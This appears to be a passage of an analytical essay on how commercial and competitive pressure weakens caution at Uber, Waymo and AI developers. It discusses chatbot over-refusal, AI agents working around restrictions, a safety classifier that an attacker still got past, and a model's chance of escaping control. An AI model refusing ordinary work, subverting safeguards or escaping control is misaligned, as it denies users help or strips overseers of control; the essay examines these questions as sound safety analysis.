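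Pressure to provide a smooth ride may have been one reason Uber's engineers made its self-driving car less cautious. Business Insider reported in late 2018, based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees, that leaders of the self-driving unit feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, might cancel the project. They planned to impress him with a ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks after that, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

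The timing suggests that the demonstration may have influenced the decision, but the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. They argued that a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers, and that in a real emergency the operator would already have taken over. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* puts more weight on the demonstration, on the grounds that the project's survival depended on it.

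The two explanations are compatible, because false alarms are both dangerous and unpleasant for passengers. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee's point that more cautious software brakes more often when it doesn't need to. Uber could have reduced false alarms by improving the software's perception or by testing away from public roads for longer. Suppressing the response to alarms was quicker, and Uber also wanted to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. There is good evidence that Uber was under commercial pressure and that its precautions fell short of what it knew about pedestrians. It is less certain that the pressure caused the decision on braking.

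### Waymo: more assertive cars, school buses and freeways

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for excessive politeness, but by late 2025 riders and other drivers in San Francisco were describing more assertive driving. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports cars changing lanes in a tunnel, pulling away as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the bumper, and making an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in such a busy city.

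Ludwick's other reason was that passive cars disrupt traffic. If a delivery truck blocks the lane, for instance, a Waymo car will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as most people would. This is a reasonable response to the harm a stationary car can do. Waymo therefore had both commercial and safety motives for changing how its cars drive, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

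Two kinds of failure drew regulators' attention over the following year. In Austin, Texas, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district had counted 20 cases that school year by December 2025, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined because it believed its recent software changes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

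Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, according to its recall filing, published by NHTSA. The recall covered more than 3,000 cars (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). But on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). By then the district had counted 24 illegal passes (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

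Waymo could have paused service fairly safely by keeping its robotaxis in the depot during the school run. Parked there, they would have blocked nobody, and the company would mainly have lost fares and caused passengers some inconvenience. It trusted its fix instead, and the later violation showed that it had been too confident.

The other failures were on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. In one, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets for the second time that year.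 *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company also recalled more than 4,400 cars after at least eight similar entries into closed lanes in just over a month.

None of these accounts links the school-bus or freeway failures to the more assertive driving, and Bindley's article mentions neither failure. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts are puzzled by the freeway problems. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) points instead to expansion, which keeps putting the cars in situations they aren't prepared for. A car that doesn't recognise a row of cones may enter a closed lane even if it normally drives timidly. The attempt to pass the patrol cars looks more like a result of assertive driving, but one incident isn't enough to establish the link.

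Waymo's crash record also suggests that its cars have not become reckless. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

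The figures show little sign that safety declined after the change in driving style. In December 2025, Waymo was reporting 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and about 100 million miles driven. It now reports 95 per cent fewer over 270 million miles, which implies about 97 per cent fewer in the later miles alone if the two sets of figures are comparable. They may not be entirely comparable, since the mix of cities and roads has changed. Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warning that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from old miles may be a poor guide to current cars.

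Crash statistics are also a poor guide to dangers such as passing school buses. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, 24 passes would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a collision, so an excellent crash record would be almost as likely with those passes as without them.

### Refusals and safety frameworks at AI developers

A chatbot's usual null action is to refuse. If its developer trains it to refuse anything that could conceivably help an attacker, it will also refuse a nurse asking about lethal doses or a programmer asking how to kill a process. Users notice these refusals, but the public seldom learns when a refusal stops an attack.

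Developers now advertise reductions in unnecessary refusals. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, made 45 per cent fewer of them than the previous model. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to give as much help as it safely could with a risky request instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal.

A model can refuse less often without protecting less if it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of this. An early version of its filters for dangerous requests was hard to defeat but refused too many harmless ones. A revised version lowered the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The filters increased the computing required by about 24 per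 cent, and an attacker in a later public test still found a general way round them. Even so, the researchers measured both the protection and the lost usefulness before relaxing the filters, which Uber apparently hadn't done with its brakes.

The companies acknowledge competition more openly in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar clause in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the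 whole industry should do.

Anthropic argued in its earlier clause that once a rival had created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. Whether this is true depends on the danger. If both companies' models would give the same recipe to the same criminals, the second model adds little risk. But if each model has an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping control, the second nearly doubles the total risk, from 2 to just under 4 per cent.

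In the repeated game, announcing "I will loosen if you do" can keep both firms cautious, because each fears the other's response. This threat works less well with many developers and poor information. One company's decision to loosen, or even a mistaken suspicion that it has, could then lead all the others to lower their requirements.

Companies also differ in how they describe the downsides of doing nothing. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that failing to help usually has downsides, even when it is justified, and that a refusal is never automatically safe. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft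 in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic mostly warns against refusing ordinary requests, and in its constitution it also prefers that Claude report that it can't complete a task rather than subvert a safeguard. Microsoft's rule applies to a model that has met a restriction and could get past it. The rule needs more detail for tasks that are dangerous to abandon. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave doctors with neither the old system nor the new one, so somebody has to plan a safe way to fail before the agent starts.

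### When accidents cost firms their market

The simple game leaves out what a serious accident can do to a company. After its car dragged a pedestrian, Cruise lost its permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Khosrowshahi said the following month that Uber remained "absolutely committed" to self-driving cars, but the company later gave up developing them. Automotive World's *Uber hands off self-driving development in search for profitability* attributes that decision to money. By 2025, Khosrowshahi was saying that self-driving cars would have to be about ten times safer than human drivers for people to trust them (Jones, 2025, *Uber CEO*).

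A firm that takes such losses seriously has a selfish reason to stay cautious, but that reason is weaker when accidents are rarer. In the game, loosening gains a firm 3 in the first year if its rival stays cautious. If loosening adds a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident that year, the firm does better by staying cautious if the accident would cost it more than 30, or six years of profit at 5 a year. If the added chance is 1 per cent, the accident would have to cost more than 300, or 60 years of profit. Few companies have that much to lose, and a bankrupt one can't pay for harm beyond its assets.

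The market can discourage fairly common accidents, but it does much less to discourage the rare disasters that are the main reason to plan for the worst case. The people who run a project may also have different incentives from the company. Business Insider reports that some staff at Uber's self-driving unit received bonuses for reaching milestones, and that leaders risked losing highly paid jobs if the project ended. They may worry less about a crash that might happen in a few years than about a poor demonstration in April.

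Builders also shrink the set of possibilities their planners guard against for good reasons. Waymo's cars have successfully crossed intersections with dark traffic lights thousands of times, which is evidence that they need fewer checks there. Thousands of crossings are weak evidence, however, about a failure that happens once in a million crossings, so the same data can justify removing one precaution but not another.

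### Making it easier to stay cautious

In the game, a penalty of more than 3 for loosening makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator can impose such a penalty before anyone gets hurt. California did so with its freeway ban, which lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Cars enter closed lanes far more often than they kill someone there, so a regulator that acts on these entries gives companies much faster feedback than crashes would.

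After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended requiring anyone who tests automated driving on public roads to submit a safety assessment, then voluntary, for the federal regulator to evaluate. It also urged Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they will deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. Under both proposals, companies would have to justify their precautions to reviewers who don't benefit from a smoother ride.

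If a city fined companies for every car that blocked a street but couldn't detect near misses, it would increase the pressure on them to make their cars less cautious, much like the public criticism that Koopman suspected was behind Cruise's pull-over. Regulators therefore need to count unsafe movement as well as unsafe stopping.

Companies can also agree on limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers accept evolving limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity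 of 10.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve capabilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

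Kaplan's objection matters because this kind of agreement depends on each company being able to see what the others are doing. If a developer can exceed the limit without changing its score, its rivals will notice late, and in the repeated game, delay weakens the incentive to cooperate. His willingness to publish figures is still useful, since companies can improve a shared measure with known flaws. But a limit on capability doesn't by itself keep anyone cautious. The harder part of OpenAI's proposal is deciding which safeguards are adequate and who checks them.

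An easier remedy is for builders to write down why they make each reduction in caution. They would note which possibility they removed or which response they weakened, what evidence supported the change, which other protections it relied on, and what would make them reverse it. An Uber engineer told Business Insider that one team might not know another had disabled a feature. A shared record could have shown that the software depended on an alert operator to brake just as the company was halving the number of operators in each car.

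The engineers who turned off Uber's emergency manoeuvres wrote that they did it for safety, but a written reason isn't always the real one. A record of the reason is more useful if it includes a claim that someone else can test. The engineers assumed that the operator would take over in time. Uber could have checked this assumption using footage from the cameras it already had pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed it.
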